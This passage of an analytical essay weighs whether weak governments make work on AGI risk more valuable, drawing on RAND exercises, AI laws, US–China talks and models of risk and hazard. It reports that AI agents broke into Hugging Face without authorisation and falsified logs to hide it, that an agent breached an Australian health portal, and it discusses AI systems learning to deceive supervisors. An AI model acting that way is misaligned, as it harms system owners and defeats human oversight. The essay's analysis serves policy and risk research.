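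The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run they wanted to shut down systems at risk but doubted the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that build and run them. They also did not think the United States had a plan for responding to such an attack or the means to carry out that response.

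Many players thought that responding effectively to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This conclusion depends heavily on the scenario, because RAND had decided how far the agents would spread. The doubts about shutting systems down are more informative because they concern what the real government could do in 2025. Still, the players had no time to prepare, and RAND designed the exercise to find gaps, so the results don't measure how often a real committee would fail.

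Another scenario, Two Moonshots, tested what officials would want to achieve. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of it in a second report, *Infinite Potential*. The players heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for support.

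The players' split resembled James Miller's race. Those more worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. All the players faced the same crisis, so better information about events would not have been enough to make them agree.

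Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises.

### Rules made in advance

The European Union has gone further than most governments in making rules before a crisis. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

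Days before those powers began, the EU postponed another part of the same law, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring will have to meet the law's safety requirements from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Makers of certain products that contain AI will have to meet them from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

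The delay left the rules for the most capable models in place, so it matters less for AGI than it may seem. It is better evidence of how well governments carry out their laws. The EU passed a detailed law and then could not put all of it into effect on time, even though it had chosen the timetable itself. By December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers over general-purpose models for only four months. It is not yet clear whether it would use them against a large American company and risk a dispute with the United States.

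Some US states have acted before Congress. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety plans for their most capable models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois lawmakers have addressed the same companies in SB 315. These companies serve the whole country, so one state's rules can change what they do everywhere. But Congress can override state laws, and a state cannot negotiate a treaty with China.

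The British government said in 2024 that it would seek to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill to do so. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, so it may notice a dangerous model earlier than most countries. But without a law on such models, the government depends heavily on the companies to act on what the institute finds.

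### The incidents of summer 2026

Muehlhauser set out a hopeful argument that visible signals would prompt elites to take safety measures, and governments got some very visible signals in summer 2026.

In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did this without permission during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, as VOA recounts in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, part of its Medicare system. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, but in both, AI systems did harm that their developer had not authorised, which is much closer to what MIRI feared than a chatbot giving bad advice.

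The table counts the days from Hugging Face's public disclosure of the break-in. Its dates come from OpenAI's own account and from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | 41 |
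| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | About 55 |
| 25 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | 71 |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a safety accord | 75 |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a new AI office | 80 |

OpenAI had paused some of its training by then. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, was also investigating AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so it could not have been a response to that disclosure. The EU's new enforcement powers took effect in August only because legislators had chosen that date two years earlier.

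The accord of 29 September covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promises faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. Trump said that he would appoint somebody to oversee it, and five days later named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the name Trump prefers for AI.)

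Muehlhauser's prediction was therefore fairly accurate on timing. A Senate inquiry, an accord, a new office and an agreement between rival powers all came in less than three months. We can't be sure that the incidents caused all of this, because prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for tighter regulation for other reasons. But an agreement on AI incidents is unlikely to have followed several of them so soon by coincidence.

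The prediction was less accurate about the content of these steps, none of which legally required an AI company to make its systems safer. Trump still opposed new limits. At the September summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also called for care.

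The American government acted faster and more forcefully when the issue was competition. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip company Nvidia (he later returned) after admitting to an affair with a former executive of a firm suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. By early December, the United States had introduced new export controls, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The controls target smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting powerful AI chips in other countries' data centres. Unlike the accord, they are legally binding, and they have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models.

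This comparison is not entirely fair, because officials could extend the limits on chip exports to China that the United States has had since 2022, but they had no similar federal law for making AI companies control their agents. That difference also reflects what the government wanted over several years, though. The export limits show that the government can carry out quite technical AI policies when it considers them important, so general incompetence is a poor explanation for its weaker response to the break-ins.

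### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States have met on AI at least once since the incidents. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but that meeting did not lead to regular talks.

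The next day, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both on 26 September. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" throughout and the Chinese one to AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

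UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dated the US–China AI dialogue to 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) was still discussing what the next round should cover, and suggested looking at what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, only the September meeting was firmly established.

The agreement left the hardest details for later. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese source close to the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that specific problems would have to wait until November. The article suggests that the two sides should decide which AI behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to report one. If China would report an AI agent that entered a hospital's computers but the United States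 would report only one that caused deaths, each could follow the agreement as it understood it and still surprise the other.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would also need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. New York's 72-hour rule would provide some of this information, but to the state government rather than the federal one. So the channel depends on domestic laws that the American federal government has shown little desire to pass.

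Even so, the channel could help with the problem that troubled the players in RAND's exercise. If an AI agent built in one country broke into important systems in the other, the victim would need to know quickly whether the break-in was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called the hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either side could assure the other that an attack was not deliberate. A government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so a phone call would be most useful if it came with evidence, such as records of what the agent did. Neither government will find it easy to share those records with a rival.

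Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would check compliance. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but it is hard to tell what either military must now do differently.

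Experts disagree about how much further the talks could go. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes limits hard to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to talk, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

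Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the need for cooperation would grow as the technology advanced. But he also supported preserving the American lead. On 4 December, China's foreign ministry accused unnamed countries of using export controls to create a "technological iron curtain". China had proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. These controls might slow the spread of dangerous tools even if China's motive is to protect its own security.

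### What the public and forecasters expect

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults and 53% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. More than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough.

In a later Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States. A median of 53% trusted the EU, which has the strictest AI law, to do so. Fewer trusted the two governments with the most influence over AGI, the United States (37%) and China (27%).

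These answers probably reflect people's feelings towards their governments more than AI policy. About nine in ten Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, though India has no law like the EU's AI Act. Only about a fifth of Greeks, who live under that Act, trusted theirs. Distrust could still have practical effects, as the COVID-19 studies suggested. A distrusted government might struggle to persuade companies to disclose incidents, or the public to accept the kind of emergency shutdown RAND's players wanted.

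Experts disagree far more about the danger itself. In a 2024 study, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Both figures had barely changed from before the discussion.

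They disagreed about, among other things, society's capacity to respond. That disagreement can lead to very different risk estimates even among people who expect the same technology. As an invented example, suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance of AI systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. One believes governments and companies would stop 99 out of 100 such catastrophes, and the other believes they would stop 60. The first puts the risk at 0.5% and the second at 20%, a forty-fold difference.

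Events since 2024 should make both sides a little less confident. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the view of sceptics who expected companies to keep their agents under control, as the September agreements are for worried forecasters who expected governments to ignore such things.

### How far the record supports pessimism

An optimist can point to how quickly governments reacted. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, whereas the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel within 11 weeks of an AI incident that killed nobody. The EU gained powers over the most capable models before anyone had built AGI, and New York's law will soon provide information about incidents that companies might otherwise not disclose. All this happened while AGI was still a strange idea to many politicians. If the signals become clearer, as Paul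 Christiano expected, governments may build on these measures and respond more strongly next time.

A pessimist would argue that these steps fall short of what it would take to prevent a catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol took longer, but it required countries to cut specific chemicals by specific amounts. The incident channel doesn't require anyone to make AI safer, and the two governments had not published a definition of an incident. The White House accord relies on promises from the companies it is meant to restrain. Washington and Beijing also continued to treat AI mainly as a contest, as Miller predicted.

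The pessimist has the stronger case about the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The improvement in 2026 was mainly in noticing the danger, which can help only so much if coordination remains poor. In an invented example, governments have a 50% chance of noticing the danger, a 70% chance of wanting to reduce it, a 70% chance of carrying out measures that work, and a 30% chance of coordinating. Their overall chance of success is then about 7%. Raising the chance of noticing to 90% raises the overall chance to only about 13%.

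But this calculation treats the four parts as fixed, and McGuire and Bessent disagree about whether they are. McGuire's view implies that rivalry limits cooperation and that the two countries have nearly reached that limit, whereas Bessent's implies that the growing danger will itself make them cooperate more. The next serious incident will provide some evidence about who is right, especially if it spreads from one country to the other. If one government warned the other within hours and provided records that the other could check, that would be much stronger evidence of cooperation than another announcement.

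## Whether a higher risk makes risk reduction worth more

A larger AGI risk raises the most that anyone could gain by reducing it, but no donor or researcher can remove the whole risk. They can reduce it a little, and how much a given effort reduces it may depend on how large the risk is. A larger risk therefore doesn't necessarily make that effort worth more, though people who want more effort because they expect governments to fail often assume it does.

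### Fractions and percentage points

Suppose a research programme removes a tenth of the risk. A 2% risk falls to 1.8%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. A 40% risk falls to 36%, a gain of 4 points, so the programme does twenty times as much good in the more dangerous world. If the programme instead takes one percentage point off the risk in either world, it does the same amount of good in both, and the higher risk is no reason to do more.

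It is reasonable to assume that a project removes a fixed fraction of the risk when the risk has one main cause. If a flaw in how companies train AI could cause a catastrophe, a project with a 10% chance of finding a fix that everyone adopts removes a tenth of that risk, however likely the catastrophe was.

A higher risk is a weaker reason to work on reducing it when the risk has many causes. If a single danger has a 20% chance of killing everyone and there are no others, removing it raises the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. If there are ten such dangers, independent of one another, the chance of surviving them all is about 11%, and removing one raises it to about 13%, a gain of less than 3 percentage points.

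Bad government could raise the risk in ways that make reducing it either more or less valuable. If officials neglect one flaw, that flaw is more likely to be fatal, so fixing it becomes more valuable. But if they neglect everything, many dangers remain at once, and someone who deals with only one of them achieves less.

### The logistic success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a general version of this problem in a 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a drone company whose head doesn't take security seriously. She asks a security expert, Coral, to advise him, since raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, moving the odds against it from 1,000,000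 to 1 to 200,000 to 1, but both round to a 0.0% chance. If the project had started with a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, P/(1 − P). If each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same amount, then a graph of P against effort is an S-shaped curve, the logistic success curve. Its steepness at any point is proportional to

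P × (1 − P)

The gain from a small effort is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. This product is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. A small effort therefore adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as at 1%. The curve is symmetrical, so effort also adds little when success is almost certain. An effort large enough to double the odds raises a 1% chance to about 2%, a 50% chance to about 67%, and a 90% chance to about 95%.

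Elections work similarly. Another thousand volunteers might decide a close race, but they will rarely change the result for a candidate who is thirty points behind or ahead. Nobody has measured such a curve for AGI, and it may not be exactly logistic. But if success requires passing some threshold of safety, effort should matter most when the world is near that threshold.

A very small reduction in risk can still be worth having when the stakes are high enough. Raising humanity's chance of survival from one in a million to five in a million would save 32,000 of eight billion lives in expectation. Whether that is a good use of money depends on what it costs and what else the money could do, as it would for a charity that saved 32,000 people from malaria.

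### Where humanity is on the curve

In 2022 Yudkowsky concluded that humanity was very near the bottom of the curve. MIRI had not worked out how to control AGI, and he expected nobody else to do so in time. Better tools for looking inside AI systems might let a researcher warn that a system could be planning to deceive its developers. But he thought managers would continue the work anyway, because the warning would be uncertain and their rivals would be close behind. Even if the most careful companies stopped, he expected another company to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

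He suggested that people judge their work by how much it multiplied the odds of survival, rather than give up. One reason was that people who keep improving poor odds will be ready if they get unexpectedly lucky. Still, he wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and was now trying a little less hard, which fits the curve.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, replied in 2023 that humanity was in the part of the curve where extra effort is most valuable. Even assuming that the groups working on catastrophic AI risk would hardly grow and would have no surprising insights, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%.

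Karnofsky thought it might be fairly easy to control AI systems of roughly human ability. Companies could train some AI systems to look for faults in others, or try to provoke dangerous behaviour so they could train it away. He was not sure that any of this would work, but a company might do it for ordinary commercial reasons. If it did work, safe systems would greatly outnumber unsafe ones and could help with safety research, find security holes, and produce demonstrations of danger that convinced governments to act.

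Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI systems might become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone had safe systems to help. It might be hard to build even human-level AI without ambitious goals of its own. And a few unsafe systems might cause a catastrophe even when heavily outnumbered. He thought each of these less likely than not, but that alone does not make success probable. If the objections were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only about a 22% chance that all three were wrong. But 22% is still much higher on the curve than where Yudkowsky put humanity.

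Their disagreement also affects how to interpret government failures. Karnofsky expected society to handle AI messily, with many good measures ignored and others badly enforced, but he did not think this had to end in catastrophe. He wrote that most successful human efforts look like a mess from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. Yudkowsky thought AGI would leave much less room for error, more like building a rocket, where a design mistake usually causes an explosion.

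Some developments since then count against Karnofsky's view. He was reassured that the best models of 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results. He worried that more reinforcement learning could teach systems to deceive their supervisors, and companies have since made it a much larger part of training. But governments and AI companies reacted more to the incidents of 2026 than Yudkowsky's account suggests, though mostly without binding rules.

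A donor who can't tell whether Yudkowsky or Karnofsky is right can give some weight to both views. Suppose she gives 90% weight to a world where the chance of survival is 1% and 10% weight to a world where it is 50%. Work that doubles the odds of survival raises that chance by about 1 percentage point in the first world and about 17 in the second, for a weighted average of about 2.5. Nearly two thirds of this average gain comes from the less likely world, so even someone who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky may have good reason to choose work that would help if Karnofsky were right.

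Yudkowsky would accept only part of this reasoning. He warned people not to pick a hopeful assumption and plan as if it were true, because they rarely stop at one. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, is planning for a world with only about a 3% chance of existing. The donor above avoids that mistake as long as 10% is her honest estimate and she doesn't raise it whenever she finds a project she likes.

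### A model in which effort reduces hazard

Effort may still do a lot of good even when the risk is far above 50%. In a November 2026 working paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan models an AI company over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Gan assumes that the company normally uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers, and 5% for safety research. In the model, humans have a 75% chance of losing control of AI if the company keeps to this split.

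A regulator then moves some computing power from customers to safety research. In the best schedule Gan found without changing capability research, safety gets more than a third of the computing power at the start, and its share falls back to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. The risk drops from 75% to 51%, and customers lose services equal to about two months of their average use over the period. Early safety work is especially valuable because the knowledge it produces reduces the danger at every later stage. If safety instead gets a constant share and customers lose the same amount of services, the risk falls only to about 58%.

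Gan also tried the policy with lower starting risks. It cut a 25% risk to about 14%, a 10% risk to 5.3%, and a 5% risk to 2.6%. So the policy reduced risk by 24 percentage points at the original, higher starting risk, but by only 2.4 points when the starting risk was 5%.

The pattern is simpler when expressed as hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and

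chance of survival = e^(−H)

The policy removes just under half of the cumulative hazard in every case. It reduces the hazard from 1.39 to 0.71 when the initial risk is 75%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when the initial risk is 25%.

This regularity comes from how Gan set up the model. He assumes that safety knowledge reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, so the results illustrate that assumption and are not evidence for it. He took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example puts the risk at 40% if developers have to make a case that their systems are safe, and Gan treats that lower risk as the result of a year's pause at the start. As he points out, his figures show what such judgments imply and are not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. He also assumes that a regulator can enforce the policy and that the danger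 ends after the 18 months.

Halving the hazard H raises the chance of survival from s to √s, a gain of √s − s. This gain is largest when the baseline risk is 75%, where survival rises from 25% to 50%. For a very small proportional cut in hazard, the gain is largest at a baseline risk of about 63%.

The table compares three ways of describing a successful effort. It gives the percentage points that each adds to the chance of survival.

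| Baseline risk | Risk halved | Odds of survival doubled | Cumulative hazard halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

The three are almost the same when the risk is small, but they differ enormously when it is 99%. At that level, someone who describes a project as "halving the risk" has assumed away most of what worries Yudkowsky.

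Because the last two columns rise and then fall, learning that governments are incompetent can either raise or lower the value of reducing the risk. One researcher might think the risk from AGI would be 10% with competent governments and 50% with incompetent ones. If she learns that governments are incompetent, the gain from doubling the odds of survival rises from 4.7 percentage points to 16.7. For a colleague who puts the two risks at 50% and 90%, the same discovery lowers the gain from 16.7 points to 8.2.

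Most participants in the 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study resembled the first researcher, since even the concerned group's median estimate was only 20%. When the risk starts at 20% or lower, a moderate increase makes the same proportional effort more valuable under all three assumptions. So a larger danger does leave more to gain for most of these forecasters, but not for Yudkowsky. This also assumes that bad government doesn't make the work less effective. If a project needs a government to apply it, bad government may reduce its value by more than the higher risk increases it.

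### If the danger returns every century

Surviving AGI may be worth less if governments handle it badly. Governments that nearly lose control of AGI may handle the next dangerous technology just as badly, in which case the people who survive AGI may not live long afterwards. The analysis so far has assumed that survival is worth the same in every scenario.

The philosopher David Thorstad studied this problem in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He started from a simple model by another philosopher, Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and in each century humanity faces the same risk, r, of extinction. If people survive this century, they get its value, then a chance of 1 − r of getting the next one, and so on:

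value of surviving this century = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 centuries of human life in expectation, compared with 50 if the risk is 2%.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and does not affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the value of the work is

f × r × (v/r) = f × v

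Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk was 20% or 2%. Halving a higher risk removes more of it, but a higher risk also makes the expected future shorter by the same factor.

If competent governments would keep the risk at 2% per century and incompetent ones at 20%, halving it this century lowers it by one percentage point under competent governments and ten under incompetent ones. But each point is worth ten times as much under competent governments, because survivors can expect a future ten times as long. The higher risk and the shorter expected future under incompetent governments therefore cancel exactly, and halving this century's risk is worth the same in either case.

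If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, a higher risk makes it less valuable. Removing one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. The logistic curve gives a similar result. Doubling this century's odds of survival is worth 0.49 centuries at a recurring risk of 2%, 0.44 at 20% and 0.09 at 90%. If the logistic curve and a constant recurring risk are both right, a higher risk never makes this work more valuable.

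Thorstad also tried letting later centuries become more valuable, for example because more people live in them or live better. This makes survival more valuable, but it hurts the pessimist even more, since a high risk makes it unlikely that anybody will reach those better centuries. The tenth century from now might be worth ten times as much as this one (linear growth) or a hundred times as much (quadratic growth). Removing a tenth of this century's risk has the following value in centuries like the present one:

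| How value grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear growth | 0.5 | 5 |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5 | 495 |

Preventing extinction is still important, since even half a century of human life covers billions of people. Thorstad accepts that benefits to people alive now could justify some work on extinction risk. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty, a claim that usually rests on the huge number of people who could live in the distant future.

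Donors who care only about people alive today can ignore most of his argument. For them, saving a given number of lives this century is worth the same whatever happens next century, so the length of the future doesn't cancel the higher risk. They can simply ask how many percentage points of risk their work removes. Donors who care about the very long term have more reason to ask whether governments will still be incompetent in 300 years.

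In the model, a permanent improvement is also worth much more than a temporary one. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20%, halving it for one century is worth half a century, while halving it in every century is worth five centuries. Permanently turning the incompetent governments above into the competent ones would cut the risk from 20% to 2% each century, which would be worth 45 centuries. This is a reason to look for lasting changes, but few reforms last even one century, and the model doesn't show that anyone knows how to make one that does.

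### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. According to the time of perils hypothesis, extinction risk is high now because people have acquired powerful technology before learning to control it, but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea.

The cancellation disappears if only the present century is dangerous. Surviving it then leads to a long and safe future, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

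f × r × (v/later risk)

The present risk is no longer in the denominator, so doubling it doubles the value of any effort that removes a fixed fraction of it. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 20 centuries when the present risk is 20% and 2 centuries when it is 2%. For such efforts, the original premise that a larger danger leaves more to gain is true again.

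Thorstad calculated how the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk changes if the perils last longer. The next table uses his figures for a 20% risk in each perilous century, with values again in centuries of human life.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

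So the period of high risk must be short, and the later risk must be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to do a great deal to survive it. The other is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do today, so they might do better to enjoy the time they have.

In this model, the effect of pessimism also depends on how long the perils last. If they last N centuries, the part of risk reduction's value that comes from reaching safety rises with the risk per century until that risk is 1/N, then falls. The turning point is 50% for two perilous centuries and 10% for ten. If bad governments raised the risk per century from 10% to 20%, risk reduction would become more valuable if the perils last two centuries, but less valuable if they last ten.

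When Thorstad posted an earlier version of his argument online as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, some readers objected that a constant risk is implausible for statistical reasons. We don't know how dangerous the world is, and if humanity is still here in a thousand years, that will suggest it was fairly safe all along. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% per century, so the average today is 10.5%. Humanity is far more likely to survive ten centuries at 1% than at 20%, so anyone alive after that should put the average risk at about 3%.

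This makes the expected future much longer, but reducing risk is less valuable than that suggests. Another participant pointed out that work on extinction risk mostly helps if the world is dangerous, while the long future mostly comes if the world is safe. In the example, surviving this century is worth 100 centuries at a risk of 1% and 5 centuries at a risk of 20%. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century in either world, and so half a century overall. Multiplying the average reduction (5.25 percentage points) by the average future (52.5 centuries) wrongly gives about 2.8 centuries. For a pessimist, halving the risk is worth more than half a century only if the world is dangerous now and becomes safe later.

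### Whether societies will make themselves safe

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad found little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk by so much. One form of wisdom would be for countries to act together for everyone's benefit. But if a country with 5% of the world's people started to care about all of them, the number it cared about would grow only twentyfold. The pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1%, or by a factor of 2,000, to 0.01%. People who expect governments to keep handling dangerous technology badly have even less reason to rely on a sudden growth in wisdom.

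In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason for hope. In his model, society divides its workers and scientists between producing goods and producing safety. More consumption raises the risk of extinction, and more safety work lowers it. As people become richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should shift more effort into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls quickly towards zero.

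Thorstad considered this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he had several doubts. The pessimists he had in mind worry mainly about dangers like AI and engineered diseases, which come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Tools for pushing asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could push them towards it.

His other objection is that Aschenbrenner's result assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. Aschenbrenner himself noted that it may not. Each country pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the work to others. Short election cycles and the neglect of future generations make this worse. If governments are as incompetent as the pessimist believes, they could fail to spend enough on safety even when growing wealth lets them afford it.

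Economic growth might help even without wise spending. Gan summarises a 2026 paper in which Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate the risk of staying at a given level of technology from the risk of moving to the next one. They show that faster technological development can lower the total risk if staying is also dangerous. For example, if humanity can't live safely with its present weapons but could with better defences, a slow government would prolong the danger. But moving faster doesn't remove the risk of the move itself. If most of the danger of AGI comes from building it, building it sooner reduces the total risk only a little.

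### Whether AGI could end the perils

AGI itself may be the best reason to expect the perils to end. Thorstad set this possibility aside because it raised too many questions about AI to settle in one paper, so his doubts that wisdom or wealth will end the perils do not refute it.

One version, which Thorstad attributes to Nick Bostrom, is that AI could put civilisation under a single authority able to manage all remaining dangers. Carl Shulman has suggested a broader route, which *Duration of the time of perils* describes. He expects the chance of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because cheap detection and sterilisation would stop dangerous diseases. He also thinks that AI systems with safe goals could block those with dangerous ones, and that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Another participant in the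 discussion of Thorstad's argument described AI as a one-off danger, because if the first superhuman AI does not destroy humanity, it can help deal with any dangerous AI that comes later.

On this view, government incompetence would matter mainly before AGI arrived, because AI could then take over much of what governments do badly. But someone would still have to agree to Shulman's treaties and tell the AI police what to enforce. Governments that could not cooperate before AGI might use it against each other afterwards. A system stable enough to keep peace for billions of years could also keep a cruel or foolish government in power for just as long.

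Shulman thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a stable and safe state, but his argument works with a much smaller chance. He thought Thorstad's conclusion would need near-certainty that humanity would never reach such a state. Suppose the risk in a safe state is 0.01% per century, so that surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries if it leads there. With a 50% chance of reaching that state, survival is worth about 5,000 centuries. With a 1% chance it is worth more than 100, compared with 5 if the risk stays at 20% for ever.

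Bad government can therefore make AGI work more valuable by raising the risk, and less valuable by making lasting safety less likely. Suppose competent governments would give a 5% risk from AGI and a 50% chance of lasting safety afterwards, while incompetent ones would give a 20% risk and a 10% chance of lasting safety. Halving the risk from AGI would be worth about 125 centuries with competent governments and about 100 with incompetent ones. The work is worth slightly less with incompetent governments because the risk is four times as large but lasting safety is only a fifth as likely. If incompetent governments left a 25% chance of lasting safety instead of 10%, the same work would be worth about 250 centuries, twice as much as with competent ones.

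## Whether weak governments leave cheap and useful work undone

Bad government might also make direct risk work more valuable by leaving cheap and useful measures for others to fund. A donor's money would then achieve more, even if the danger were no larger than under a good government. This was easy to believe in 2013, when few people worked on AGI risk, but by 2026 the field had far more private money.

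### The value of the next dollar

80,000 Hours expects returns to be roughly logarithmic. If S is total spending on the work and k measures how useful the work is, then

total good = k × ln(S)

and the next dollar does k/S of good. Suppose private donors spend $0.2 billion a year, and a competent government would add $2 billion to the same work. Total spending is $2.2 billion if the government joins in and $0.2 billion if it stays out. The next private dollar therefore does 2.2/0.2 = 11 times as much good when the government stays out.

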